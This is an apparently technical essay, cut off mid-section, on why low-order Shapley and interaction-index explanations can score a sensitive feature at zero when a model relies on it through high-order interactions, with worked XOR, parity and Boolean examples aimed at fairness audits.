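# Sensitive features that act only through high-order interactions: what low-order Shapley explanations miss and how to test for it

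## How a model can use a feature that its explanation scores at zero

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its share in the output. In a credit model, the features might include income, postcode and age. Many of the best-known methods use the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a payoff among players that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, and later variants also score pairs or larger groups of features.

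Auditors sometimes use these scores to check whether a model uses a sensitive feature, meaning one that it should not use, such as race or sex in lending, or a cue that marks an input as a safety test. A model can use a sensitive feature even when the feature's score is zero or close to it. This can happen even if the software computed every score correctly and nobody tried to hide anything. Two yes-or-no attributes are enough to produce it.

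### A lender that decides by parity

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) is a paper on subgroup fairness, which concerns whether a model treats combinations of groups alike as well as the groups themselves. It describes a classifier that labels people positive or negative, and the example here changes those labels to loan decisions. Half the applicants are black and half are white, half are men and half are women, and race and gender are independent. The model approves black men and white women and refuses everyone else.

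A loan model approves every black man and no black woman. It uses only race and gender, and changing either one reverses the decision for any applicant. Yet an auditor who compares men with women finds that the model approves 50% of each, and a comparison of black and white applicants gives the same result.

If we code race as 1 for black and 0 for white, and gender as 1 for female and 0 for male, the model approves exactly when the two bits differ, which is the logical function XOR. XOR is the two-bit case of a parity function, whose output depends only on whether the number of ones among its k input bits is even or odd.

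A parity over more attributes is harder to detect. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have an odd number of ones among five independent, evenly split binary attributes. If an auditor fixes any four of them, the fifth is still 0 for half of the remaining applicants and 1 for the other half, so the model approves half of them. The same holds if the auditor fixes one, two or three attributes. Together, these choices define 210 groups, all with an approval rate of 50%. The pattern appears only when the auditor fixes all five attributes. The model then approves everyone in 16 of the 32 resulting groups and no one in the rest.

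Real attributes correlate with each other and rarely split evenly, so nobody should expect a bank's model to cancel this neatly. Milder versions do turn up without any intent, though. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on four data sets about crime, bar exams, school performance and income. Some of these classifiers had to equalise false positive rates between groups that a single protected attribute defines. They often still had substantially unequal rates in groups defined by several protected attributes together. The data sets were small (396 to 2,053 rows), the rates come from the same data that trained the classifiers, and the study measured error rates, which is a different thing from measuring what the classifier does with an attribute. So it supports a modest claim: ordinary training can produce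 disparities that checks on one attribute at a time miss. It gives no estimate of how often a model depends on a feature through high-order combinations alone. (Looking through all the combinations for such disparities is computationally hard in the worst case.)

### From the model to a score of zero

Approval rates describe a population. An explanation method queries the model itself, so one might hope that it would catch what the rates miss.

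An explanation should detect when a model relies on a feature. A model relies on a feature if, for at least one input in a stated domain, changing that feature alone changes the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, define the opposite case: a function does not vary in a feature if changing that feature never changes the output, at any input. The lender's model relies on race in the strongest sense, because changing race alone changes the output for every applicant.

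Shapley methods do not test this directly but work from a value function, v(S), which is the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their values. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method replaces the other features' values with reference data. These are either one fixed baseline input or values drawn from a sample, in which case the method averages the model's output over them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices of this kind, and the loan example supports this.

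Take a black woman whose application the lender refused, and use a white man as the baseline. In bits, the explained input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0). There are four sets of features to keep:

| Features kept (S) | Input to the model | v(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | white man | 0 | 0 |
| race | black man | 1 | 1 |
| gender | white woman | 1 | 1 |
| race and gender | black woman | 0 | −2 |

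The last column holds the Möbius coefficients, which game theorists also know as Harsanyi dividends. The coefficient m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. In general,

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself.

The coefficient for race is v(race) − v(none) = 1 − 0 = 1, and the coefficient for gender is also 1. For the pair, it is v(both) − v(race) − v(gender) + v(none) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Either attribute alone would turn the white man's refusal into an approval, and the pair's coefficient cancels both gains. The coefficients of all subsets of S always sum to v(S), which here gives 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, a refusal.

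The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so the −2 belongs to an interaction of order 2. An explanation of order 1 lists only single features, and an explanation of order 2 also lists pairs.

To calculate Shapley values, we start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's real values one at a time, recording the change in output at each switch. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines a feature's Shapley value as the expected change from switching that feature when every order of switches is equally likely. If race is switched first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and switching gender then returns it to 0, so race gets +1 and gender gets −1. If gender is switched first, the signs are reversed. Averaging over these two orders gives both features a Shapley value of 0.

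An order-1 explanation therefore attributes nothing to the woman's race and nothing to her gender, for a model that has no other inputs.

The scores are defensible because Shapley values must add up to the difference between the explained output and the baseline output, and that difference is zero here, since the lender refuses the white man too. They correctly explain why one applicant did better or worse than another, but the auditor wanted to know whether the model uses the feature.

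Changing the reference data removes this particular zero. If the missing attributes range over all four kinds of applicant equally, then v is ½ with no features kept, ½ with either one kept, and 0 with both kept. The attribute added second now changes the output by −½, so each attribute gets a Shapley value of −¼. In a comparable case with 10,000 samples, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, trained XGBoost, a widely used tree-based learner, to predict the XOR of two fair bits. SHAP gave both bits the same importance, 3.19, while every measure of dependence between the output and one bit alone was 0. The exact zero in the hand calculation is therefore specific to one applicant and one baseline, and is not a general property of XOR.

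Averaging over orderings gives each bit less credit as the parity gets longer. With k fair, independent bits, v(S) stays at ½ until the last bit joins, then jumps to 0 or 1. Each bit is last in 1/k of the orderings, so its Shapley value is plus or minus 1/(2k). That is 0.1 for five bits and 0.05 for ten, although flipping any one bit always reverses the decision. If the model also has a few strong ordinary features, a reader would probably mistake 0.05 for noise.

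The Möbius coefficients of such a parity are even starker. Every set that contains at least one bit and fewer than all k has a coefficient of exactly 0, and the full set has plus or minus ½. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use a close relative as a test case: a checkerboard in k dimensions, whose cells alternate between 0 and 1. Over uniformly distributed data its decomposition likewise has a single interaction term, of order k. Anyone who lists the Möbius coefficients of singles and pairs for a five-way parity gets a page of zeros. (Other indices spread the five-way term over the smaller sets according to rules of their own.)

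### The guarantee runs one way

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a property of Shapley values called uninformativeness, which means that a feature's value is zero if changing the feature never changes the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The converse does not hold, because a feature the model uses can also score zero if its contributions cancel. A nonzero score does show reliance, provided the computation is exact and the method fills in missing features without regard to correlations between features. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can take part in several interactions with different signs and still receive no attribution. In the loan example, race contributes +1 alone and receives half of the pair's −2, so its score is zero.

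Cancellation can also put the features in the wrong order. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which a feature relevant to the prediction scores 0 while the remaining features do not. Two bits suffice to build something similar. Let a model return a risk score of 1 whenever the first bit is on, 4 when both bits are off, and 0 when only the second is on. Explain the input with both bits on, and average over the four combinations in equal proportion. Then:

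- v(none) = 1.5
- v(first) = 1
- v(second) = 0.5
- v(both) = 1

The first bit moves the output by −0.5 when it goes first and by +0.5 when it goes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second bit moves the output by −1 when it goes first and by 0 when it goes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. Yet for this input, flipping the first bit would change the output from 1 to 0, while flipping the second would not change it.

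### Why explanations stop at pairs

Reporting all the interactions works for two bits, because an order-2 list includes the −2 that reveals the lender's use of the sensitive feature. For a real model, the list quickly becomes too long to be practical. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75,287,520 sets of five. An explanation that reports interactions only up to some chosen order is called truncated, and almost all published explanations are truncated at order 1 or 2.

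Low-order explanations leave out high-order terms partly because people would struggle to read them. Enouen and Liu (2025) note in *InstaSHAP* that a one-feature term can be plotted as a curve and a two-feature term as a heat map. A five-feature term has no comparable picture, and 75 million numbers are too many for anyone to look through.

Computation is another obstacle. Without some knowledge of the model's structure, exact scores require v(S) for every set S, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), who present *shapiq*, a software package for interactions of any order, stored the complete value functions of their benchmark problems with up to 16 features. A problem with 16 features requires 65,536 evaluations, and one with 100 would require about 10^30. Sampling methods avoid the full enumeration but introduce some error. Muschalik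 and colleagues describe the older and more popular shap package as having only one interaction index, which covers pairs of features in tree-based models, so many auditors are limited to low-order explanations by the software they use.

High-order terms are also hard to estimate, even when the auditor is willing to compute them. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard functions using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to estimate each value of v. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but with any realistic number of samples they could only detect a seven-way interaction reliably, not measure it. When they used too few samples, the estimates contained spurious lower-order effects.

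Low-order terms are often enough for the task. Enouen and Liu cite practical work in which models built only from one- and two-feature terms match the best available accuracy on many tabular data sets. This is a decent argument for building such models, but a weaker one for trusting a truncated explanation of another model, which may use high-order interactions even if the task doesn't require them. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments on small tabular data sets, a nearest-neighbour classifier (one that copies the labels of the most similar training examples) showed very high-order interactions and was usually less accurate than a model with no interactions at all.

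### What "does not use the feature" might mean

Auditors will go on working with truncated explanations, so they need to know when a zero in one justifies the claim that the model does not use the feature. Enouen and Liu prove a general result for Faith-SHAP, an index that fits the best approximation of a chosen order k to the value function. The index is enough to settle every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has interactions of order k + 1 or higher. This is a worst-case result, so a particular zero may still be informative when the auditor knows something more about the model. But auditors cannot assume in general that a zero means the model does not use the feature.

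Auditors, developers and regulators also shift between several meanings of the claim that a model "does not use" a feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) catalogues what it can mean to call a feature irrelevant, and its definitions separate three claims that matter for an audit.

The strongest claim is that the model does not rely on the sensitive feature anywhere in the domain, meaning that the largest difference in output between any two inputs that differ only in that feature is zero. One counterexample refutes this claim. Proving it requires checking the whole domain, or knowing enough about the model's structure to make that unnecessary.

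A narrower claim is that the feature had no effect on this decision. Raskutti and colleagues define the local version over a small neighbourhood of the input, but for a yes-or-no attribute, the natural check is to flip it for this one person and run the model again. If a lender refuses older applicants only when they are also self-employed and new to the area, it can truthfully tell a salaried applicant of 60 that her age made no difference to her result. The model still relies on age, which would count against a self-employed newcomer of 60.

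The remaining claim concerns equal outcomes between groups. The simplest version is demographic parity, which requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute, so that every group has the same approval rate. The XOR lender satisfies this for race and for gender while relying on both for every applicant. A model can also violate parity without relying on the attribute, and this is probably far more common. For example, a model that uses only income does not rely on race, but if 60% of one group and 40% of another earn more than the cut-off, the approval rates will be 60% and 40%.

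If a model does not rely on a feature anywhere, then by definition the feature has no effect on any single decision. Neither claim implies equal outcomes or follows from them. An attribution score for one applicant looks most like evidence about her own decision, though in practice people stretch it to cover the whole model. In the loan example, the score is misleading even about her own decision. The black woman's race has a Shapley value of 0 against the white male baseline, yet the lender approves the loan if the auditor changes only her race.

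## What a zero means under each interaction index

An order-2 explanation lists the loan model's only interaction, but it has no entry for a set of three or more features. The interaction index has to assign such a set's Möbius coefficient to single features, pairs, or both. Each set's score in a truncated explanation is therefore its own coefficient plus a share of the coefficient of every larger set that contains it.

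The sum can be zero because the shares cancel, or because the index gives this set no share and credits the interaction to other sets. To interpret a zero, an auditor needs to know which index produced it. The term "Shapley interactions" doesn't identify the index, because several of the 18 indices and related quantities that the shapiq package of Muschalik and colleagues computes carry Shapley's name.

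### How each index shares out a large interaction

All the indices here are linear, meaning that the score for a sum of two functions is the sum of their scores. We therefore only need to know how an index treats each coefficient separately. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn analyse several methods this way, and note that linearity and the sharing rule together fully determine the Shapley value. The same is true of the Shapley-Taylor index. Below, S is a set of |S| features with coefficient m(S), and T is a subset of S.

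The Shapley value gives m(S)/|S| to each member of S. When features are switched to their explained values in a random order, m(S) enters the output only when the last member of S is switched, so that member is credited with all of it. Each member is equally likely to be last.

The Shapley interaction index also scores pairs and larger sets. For each set S containing T, it gives T the amount m(S)/(|S| − |T| + 1). The reasoning is the same, except that the features in T now switch together as one block. The block and the other members of S make |S| − |T| + 1 items, and the block comes last in 1/(|S| − |T| + 1) of their orderings.

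These scores overlap. If three features have a joint coefficient of 1 and all other coefficients are 0, each feature scores 1/3 and each pair scores 1/2. The scores add up to 2.5, although the output changes by only 1.

Bordt and von Luxburg introduced n-Shapley values (listed as k-SII in the shapiq package), where n is the order of the explanation, and these do add up. The method keeps the Shapley interaction scores of sets of size n and corrects those of smaller sets using the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6. At order 2, each feature therefore loses half the score of every pair it belongs to. For any S with at least two members, a feature's share of m(S) drops from m(S)/|S| to m(S)(1/|S| − 1/2). If S is a pair, the new share is zero, as it should be, because the pair now has its own entry. If S has three features, it is −m(S)/6, so a positive interaction lowers the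 scores of its own members.

Shapley-Taylor of order k, by contrast, gives each set with fewer than k features its own coefficient and nothing from larger sets. If S has more than k features, the index splits m(S) equally among the subsets of S that have exactly k. In an order-2 explanation, a single feature's score is therefore v(feature) − v(none), the change in output when that feature alone moves from its reference value to its explained value. With a single baseline, a zero means only that changing this feature alone, starting from the baseline, leaves the output unchanged.

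Faith-Shap has no such simple split, because it fits its scores by regression. It chooses scores for single features and pairs so that, for each set T, the scores of everything inside T add up to approximately v(T). The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. Among n features, a set of t features gets weight 1/C(n−2, t−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The empty and full sets get such a large weight that the fit is exact there. The scores are still linear in v, so each coefficient contributes fixed fractions of its value to them. At order 2, a coefficient on three features contributes −1/6 of its value to each member and 1/2 to each pair. A coefficient on four features contributes −1/5 to each member and 3/10 to each pair.

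The Banzhaf interaction index, which extends a measure of voting power, gives T the amount m(S)/2^(|S|−|T|). This is an average over settings in which each feature outside T independently has its explained value with probability 1/2. In each setting, m(S) counts toward T's score only if all |S| − |T| remaining members of S have their explained values. Banzhaf scores generally do not add up to the change in output.

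The table lists what a lone coefficient of 1 contributes to an order-2 explanation when it belongs to a set of three features or a set of ten.

| Index | Single feature, set of 3 | Pair, set of 3 | Single feature, set of 10 | Pair, set of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (order 1) | 0.333 | none | 0.100 | none |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| n-Shapley values | −0.167 | 0.500 | −0.400 | 0.111 |
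| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.167 | 0.500 | −0.145 | 0.055 |
| Banzhaf | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Only the Shapley-Taylor scores for single features are exactly zero, and in that case the pair scores are nonzero. A lone high-order term therefore always produces some nonzero scores in an order-2 explanation, whichever of these indices the auditor uses. But those scores can be very small. For the same model and input, ten features that matter only together each get −0.4 as n-Shapley values and 0.002 under Banzhaf. Any cut-off below which an auditor treats a score as noise therefore has to depend on the index.

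Under the Shapley value, the Shapley interaction index and Banzhaf, every share has the same sign as its coefficient, so an exact zero means either that all the coefficients involved are zero or that coefficients of opposite sign cancel. Opposite signs are common in practice. Whenever either of two conditions is enough for an outcome, each condition has a positive coefficient alone and the pair has a negative one, because the second condition adds nothing once the first is met.

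Some methods divide a term unequally among its members. Integrated Gradients scores a feature by adding up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn apply it to a product of two features, the first raised to the 100th power, with a baseline of zero for both. The Shapley value credits each feature with half of the output, while Integrated Gradients credits the first with 100/101 and the second with 1/101. An auditor who looked only at the second feature's score might dismiss that feature, even though the product is zero whenever the feature is zero.

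### A model that fires on exactly two of four

Suppose a fraud model checks four markers, one of which is a sensitive feature, and flags an application for manual review when exactly two are present. The baseline application has no markers, and the application to explain has all four. Then v(S) is 1 if S contains exactly two markers and 0 otherwise.

The Möbius coefficients follow from the rule that the coefficients inside any set add up to its output:

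- A single marker produces no flag, so its coefficient is 0.
- A pair produces a flag, so its coefficient is 1.
- Three markers produce no flag, but the three pairs inside the set already add up to 3. The coefficient of the triple must be −3.
- Four markers produce no flag either. The six pairs contribute 6 and the four triples contribute −12, so the coefficient of the full set must be 6.

Each marker belongs to three pairs, three triples and the full set, so its Shapley value is 3 × 1/2 − 3 × 3/3 + 6/4 = 1.5 − 3 + 1.5 = 0. Switching the markers on one at a time gives the same result. The output goes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so the marker switched on second gets +1 and the one switched on third gets −1. Across all orders, each marker is second as often as it is third, so these contributions cancel.

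An auditor who suspected an interaction would look at pairs next. Each pair has a coefficient of 1 and belongs to two triples and the full set, so its Shapley interaction score is 1 − 2 × 3/2 + 6/3 = 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. The n-Shapley values are also zero, because the pair scores subtracted from the single markers' scores are all zero. Under Shapley-Taylor, the single markers keep their coefficients of 0, and each pair gets 1 − 2 × 3/3 + 6/6 = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

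All ten entries of the order-2 explanation are therefore zero under three interaction indices, yet adding or removing only the sensitive marker changes the model's output for 12 of the 16 possible applications.

Faith-Shap gives different scores. The markers are interchangeable, so each marker has the same score a and each pair has the same score b. The scores must add up to the output for the full set, which is 0, so 4a + 6b = 0 and b = −2a/3. The fitted output is then a for one marker, 4a/3 for two and a for three, while the true outputs are 0, 1 and 0. With the weights above, the total squared error is 8a² + 3(1 − 4a/3)², which is smallest at a = 0.3, so b = −0.2.

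An auditor can see from these scores that the markers affect the output, but the scores describe the effect badly. No marker does anything alone, and a flag requires a pair, yet a reader would conclude that each marker raises the chance of a flag by itself and that pairs of markers lower it slightly. The fitted outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are far from the actual 0, 1 and 0.

Under Banzhaf, a single marker gets 3/2 − 9/4 + 6/8 = 0 and a pair gets 1 − 3 + 6/4 = −0.5.

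| Index | Each single marker | Each pair | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients, cut off at order 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley value (order 1) | 0 | none | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0 | −0.5 | −3 |

Banzhaf gives the pairs a nonzero score and the Shapley interaction index gives them zero because the two indices average the same four numbers with different weights. The weights come from the definition of each index, not from the model. To get each number, take the output with both markers in the pair on, subtract the two outputs with only one of them on, and add the output with neither on. Muschalik and colleagues call this quantity the discrete derivative, and it depends on which of the other two markers are already on. It is 1 if neither is on,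 −2 if one is on (which can happen in two ways), and 1 if both are on. Banzhaf weights the four situations equally and gets (1 − 2 − 2 + 1)/4 = −0.5. The Shapley index gives equal weight to having zero, one or two of the other markers on, and gets (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0.

Going up one order doesn't necessarily help. Each triple has a Shapley interaction score of −3 + 6/2 = 0, so all 14 n-Shapley values of order 3 are zero. Shapley-Taylor of order 3 does reveal the interaction, giving 1 for each pair and −1.5 for each triple. At order 4, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients, as Muschalik and colleagues state for any explanation whose order equals the number of features.

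### Parity against a single baseline

With one fixed baseline, the order-2 explanation of a parity of three or more bits contains nonzero values under most of the indices, even though the parity depends on all the bits at once.

Let the model return 1 if the number of ones among k bits is even and −1 if it is odd. The baseline is all zeros and the explained input is all ones. Keeping the features in S then means setting |S| bits to one, so v(S) = (−1)^|S|. The Möbius coefficients are m(S) = (−2)^|S|, which is −2 for a single bit, 4 for a pair, −8 for a triple and 16 for a set of four. Far from being confined to the top order, they are large at every order. (The earlier five-bit parity had only a top-order coefficient because the method averaged over the removed bits.)

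With three bits, the Shapley interaction index is −2 + 2 × 4/2 − 8/3 = −2/3 for a single bit and 4 − 8/2 = 0 for a pair. With four bits, it is −2 + 3 × 4/2 − 3 × 8/3 + 16/4 = 0 for a single bit and 4 − 2 × 8/2 + 16/3 = 4/3 for a pair.

Which orders score zero depends on the length of the parity. A set of t bits in a parity of k bits scores (−2)^t/(k − t + 1) if k − t is even, and 0 if k − t is odd. This is because the discrete derivative of a parity changes sign with each bit added to the context, and the index gives each context size the same weight. Positive and negative terms therefore cancel in pairs, leaving one term only when the number of possible sizes, k − t + 1, is odd.

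For parities of two or more bits, the single-feature and pair scores are therefore never all zero under this index. An auditor who reads only the single-feature scores of a ten-bit parity will see zeros, but each pair scores 4/9 on an output that ranges from −1 to 1.

The other indices give different numbers for the same two functions:

| Index | 3 bits, single | 3 bits, pair | 4 bits, single | 4 bits, pair |
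|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |
| n-Shapley values | −2/3 | 0 | −2 | 4/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −2 | 4/3 | −2 | 4/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −2/3 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each individual bit a score of −2, however long the parity, because changing any one bit of the baseline reverses the output. Its narrow rule for single features therefore helps the auditor on this function.

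For parity, the Banzhaf index is zero at every order below the full one. It weights all contexts equally, and for any set smaller than the full set of bits, exactly half of the contexts contain an even number of the other bits, so the positive and negative derivatives cancel. An order-9 Banzhaf explanation of a ten-bit parity would contain 1,022 scores, all zero.

The Banzhaf interaction index is nonzero for the two-of-four model and zero for the parity, and the reverse is true of the Shapley interaction index. An auditor who finds a zero under one index may therefore learn something by switching to another, but no single index is always the right one to switch to.

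### Different models with the same scores

With four features, any linear order-2 index must report all zeros for some nonzero value functions. Four features have 15 nonempty subsets, so the value function has 15 free values once v(none) is fixed, but an order-2 explanation reports only ten numbers. The functions it maps to ten zeros therefore form a family with at least five degrees of freedom. This argument applies to every index above and to any other linear index. The gap grows quickly with more features. Ten features have 1,023 nonempty subsets, but an order-2 explanation reports only 55 numbers.

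Faith-Shap can also give zeros for features that affect the output, although its scores were nonzero in both test cases. One example is a risk score that is 0 with no markers, 1 with one, 0 with two, −1 with three and 0 with four. Its Möbius coefficients are 1, −2, 2 and 0 for sets of one to four markers. Faith-Shap of order 2 gives a single marker 1 − 3 × 2/6 = 0 and a pair −2 + 2 × 2/2 = 0. The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values are also all zero. This time Shapley-Taylor gives nonzero scores, with 1 for each single marker and −2/3 for each pair, and Banzhaf gives each single marker −0.5.

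Bordt and von Luxburg state that different functions can have the same n-Shapley values as long as n is smaller than the number of features. For example, the two-of-four model and a model that never flags anyone both get all zeros at orders 2 and 3. Bordt and von Luxburg also observe that Shapley values alone cannot show whether a model consists of separate effects or of complicated interactions. Each marker in the two-of-four model scores zero although it appears in seven interactions.

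The ambiguity disappears when the model has no interactions above order n, provided that the method fills in missing features without regard to their correlations with the others, or that the features are statistically independent. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n then all equal the Möbius coefficients. There are no higher-order terms to distribute among the lower-order scores, so nothing can cancel. When n = 2, a sensitive feature that scores zero alone and in every pair therefore contributes nothing to the explained prediction, relative to the chosen reference data.

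It follows from this theorem that if the three indices disagree, and the computation is exact, the model must have interactions above the explained order. In the two-of-four example, an auditor could infer such interactions because Faith-Shap gives 0.3 while the other two indices give zero. Agreement is much weaker evidence that there are no such interactions. For a three-bit parity, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap match exactly, and only Shapley-Taylor differs. These two indices distribute three-way terms in the same way, so comparing them would never reveal a three-way interaction.

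Nonzero scores can be ambiguous too. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two models. The first requires at least one of two conditions, and the input meets both. The second requires both conditions, and the input meets only one. If all four combinations of the conditions are equally likely, the pair's interaction score is −1/4 in each case. But in the first case either condition makes the other redundant, while in the second the missing condition prevents the other from having any effect. This difference is large for someone judging whether a sensitive feature mattered.

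To address this, Oh labels each feature by comparing its effect on its own with its effect in context. On synthetic functions, interaction scores alone never distinguished these two situations, while the labels identified them about three-quarters of the time. On eight real data sets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. These percentages depend on Oh's labelling rules and thresholds, so they measure how much information the labels add to the scores, not how often the scores mislead anyone.

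### The Boolean counterexamples

The two-of-four function is a hand-made example. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva examined how unusual such functions are for order-1 explanations in a series of papers on Boolean classifiers. They first compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values, and in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) they report that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They then found a problem with the exact values themselves.

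The papers compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise. The papers present predictions for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero, and others for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

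The simplest example of a zero Shapley value uses three features and comes from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). The model returns the value of the first feature if the third is 0, and the value of the second if the third is 1. The explained input is all ones, and the method averages the model's output over the removed features, with 0 and 1 weighted equally. The Shapley values are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. The third feature gets zero even though it affects the output, which it does only by selecting which of the other two values the model returns.

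The third feature has a Möbius coefficient of 0 on its own, −1/4 with the first feature and 1/4 with the second. Setting this feature to 1 makes the first feature irrelevant and the second decisive. Its Shapley value includes half of each pair coefficient, and these cancel to give 0. The three-way coefficient is 0, so an order-2 explanation under any of the indices above would list the −1/4 and the 1/4, showing the interactions that an order-1 explanation misses.

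Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the pattern also occurs with more than three features. Their construction applies any non-constant Boolean function to two separate sets of inputs and uses one more feature to select which result counts. When both sets have the same values and the function returns 1, the selector is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0. For example, a lender might read one credit file for applicants from one group and a different file for everyone else. If an applicant's two files are identical, her group membership has a Shapley value of 0.

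The construction works for every odd number of features from three upwards. It also gives a lower limit on how many functions have this problem. For nine features, the limit guarantees at least 65,534 of the 2^512 possible functions, which is too few to show how common the problem is. The paper describes its limits as fairly loose. It also discloses its rejection from NeurIPS in 2023 and recommends reading the reviews. Anyone can check the small examples by hand, so they don't depend on that decision.

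Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, consider the natural objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch between them refutes neither. They reply that an irrelevant feature should have no importance and a relevant one should have some. In support, they prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in some minimal adversarial example, a set of changes that alters the prediction and contains no smaller set that does. In their view, a score that ignores relevance misinforms people about what could change a decision.

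The objection is right as far as the Shapley value's definition goes. It divides a difference in output among the features, and nothing in that definition mentions sufficient sets. But it doesn't help someone who wants to use a zero as evidence that the model ignores a feature, because for these classifiers, relevance and reliance are closely linked. A model relies on a feature if and only if the feature is relevant for at least one input:

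- If changing a feature alone changes the prediction for some input, every sufficient set for that input must include the feature, so the feature is relevant there.
- If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, dropping it from the set allows some other input to get a different prediction. Restoring the feature's original value in that input restores the original prediction, so changing this feature alone changes the output.

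Because of this link, counterexamples in which a relevant feature scores zero matter more to an auditor than those in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. When a relevant feature scores zero, the explanation has missed a case of reliance. A nonzero score for an irrelevant feature may mislead the person whose decision is being explained, but it is still correct evidence that the model relies on the feature somewhere.

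One of their four-feature models has both problems for the input (0,0,1,1): the fourth feature is relevant but scores 0, and the third is irrelevant but scores 0.083. The model does use the third feature for other inputs, since changing (1,0,0,0) to (1,0,1,0) moves the output from 0 to 1. An auditor who assumed that the model uses only features with nonzero scores would therefore be right that it uses the third feature, but would wrongly conclude that it ignores the fourth.

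Zeros of this kind also occur in models built for other purposes. Huang and Marques-Silva analysed two published decision trees, one of them a medical tree with nine features. An irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) in the medical tree and for 82 of 486 in the other. Exact zeros on relevant features seem to be much rarer, as the paper reports them for only two inputs, both in the medical tree. These figures assume that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, which is rarely true of patients.

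In both cases, the feature that scored zero was the zone where the patient lived (rural, peri-urban or urban). It was relevant because age, zone, seizures and headache together were sufficient for the prediction. But both patients also had petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, which were sufficient by themselves in this tree. Changing the zone alone would not have changed either prediction, so an auditor would have had to examine a different patient to find out that the tree uses zone.

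## Choosing the reference data and the inputs to explain

Before computing any index, an auditor has to choose which inputs to explain and which reference data will supply the values of removed features. Either choice can change whether an index is zero.

The explanation of the two-of-four fraud model depends heavily on the baseline and on which applications are explained. Its order-2 explanation contained only zeros when the explained application had all four markers and the baseline had none. If the auditor keeps that baseline but explains all 16 possible applications, the sensitive marker has a Shapley value of 0.5 in the three applications that contain it and exactly one other marker, and 0 in the other 13. If the auditor also replaces the baseline with an equally weighted average over all 16 applications, the marker's value is nonzero for every application. Its size is 0.156 for the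 12 applications where changing the marker changes the output, and 0.094 for the other four.

### Three ways to replace a missing feature

Enouen and Liu review the three most popular ways to define a value function. Here, f is the model, x is the input being explained, and X is a random row of the reference data. As an example, suppose x is a 24-year-old student and the feature set S contains her age but not her employment status.

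- **Single baseline.** The removed features take their values from one fixed input b, so v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere). If the baseline is a retired person, the model sees a retired 24-year-old.
- **Interventional.** The removed features take their values from a random reference row, whether or not they fit the kept ones, and v(S) is the average output: v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]. The model sees 24-year-olds with every employment status in the data, including retirement.
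- **Observational.** The average covers only reference rows that share the kept values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]. The model sees only the employment statuses that 24-year-olds actually have.

The interventional version averages the single-baseline versions over all the reference rows. If the features are independent, it equals the observational version. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) says that the interventional version is more common in practice because sampling from a conditional distribution is difficult.

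The observational version can give credit to a feature that the model never reads. Return to the lender that uses only income and approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and suppose that the groups are equal in size. For a high earner from the first group, the observational value function is:

- v(none) = 0.5
- v(group) = 0.6
- v(income) = 1
- v(both) = 1

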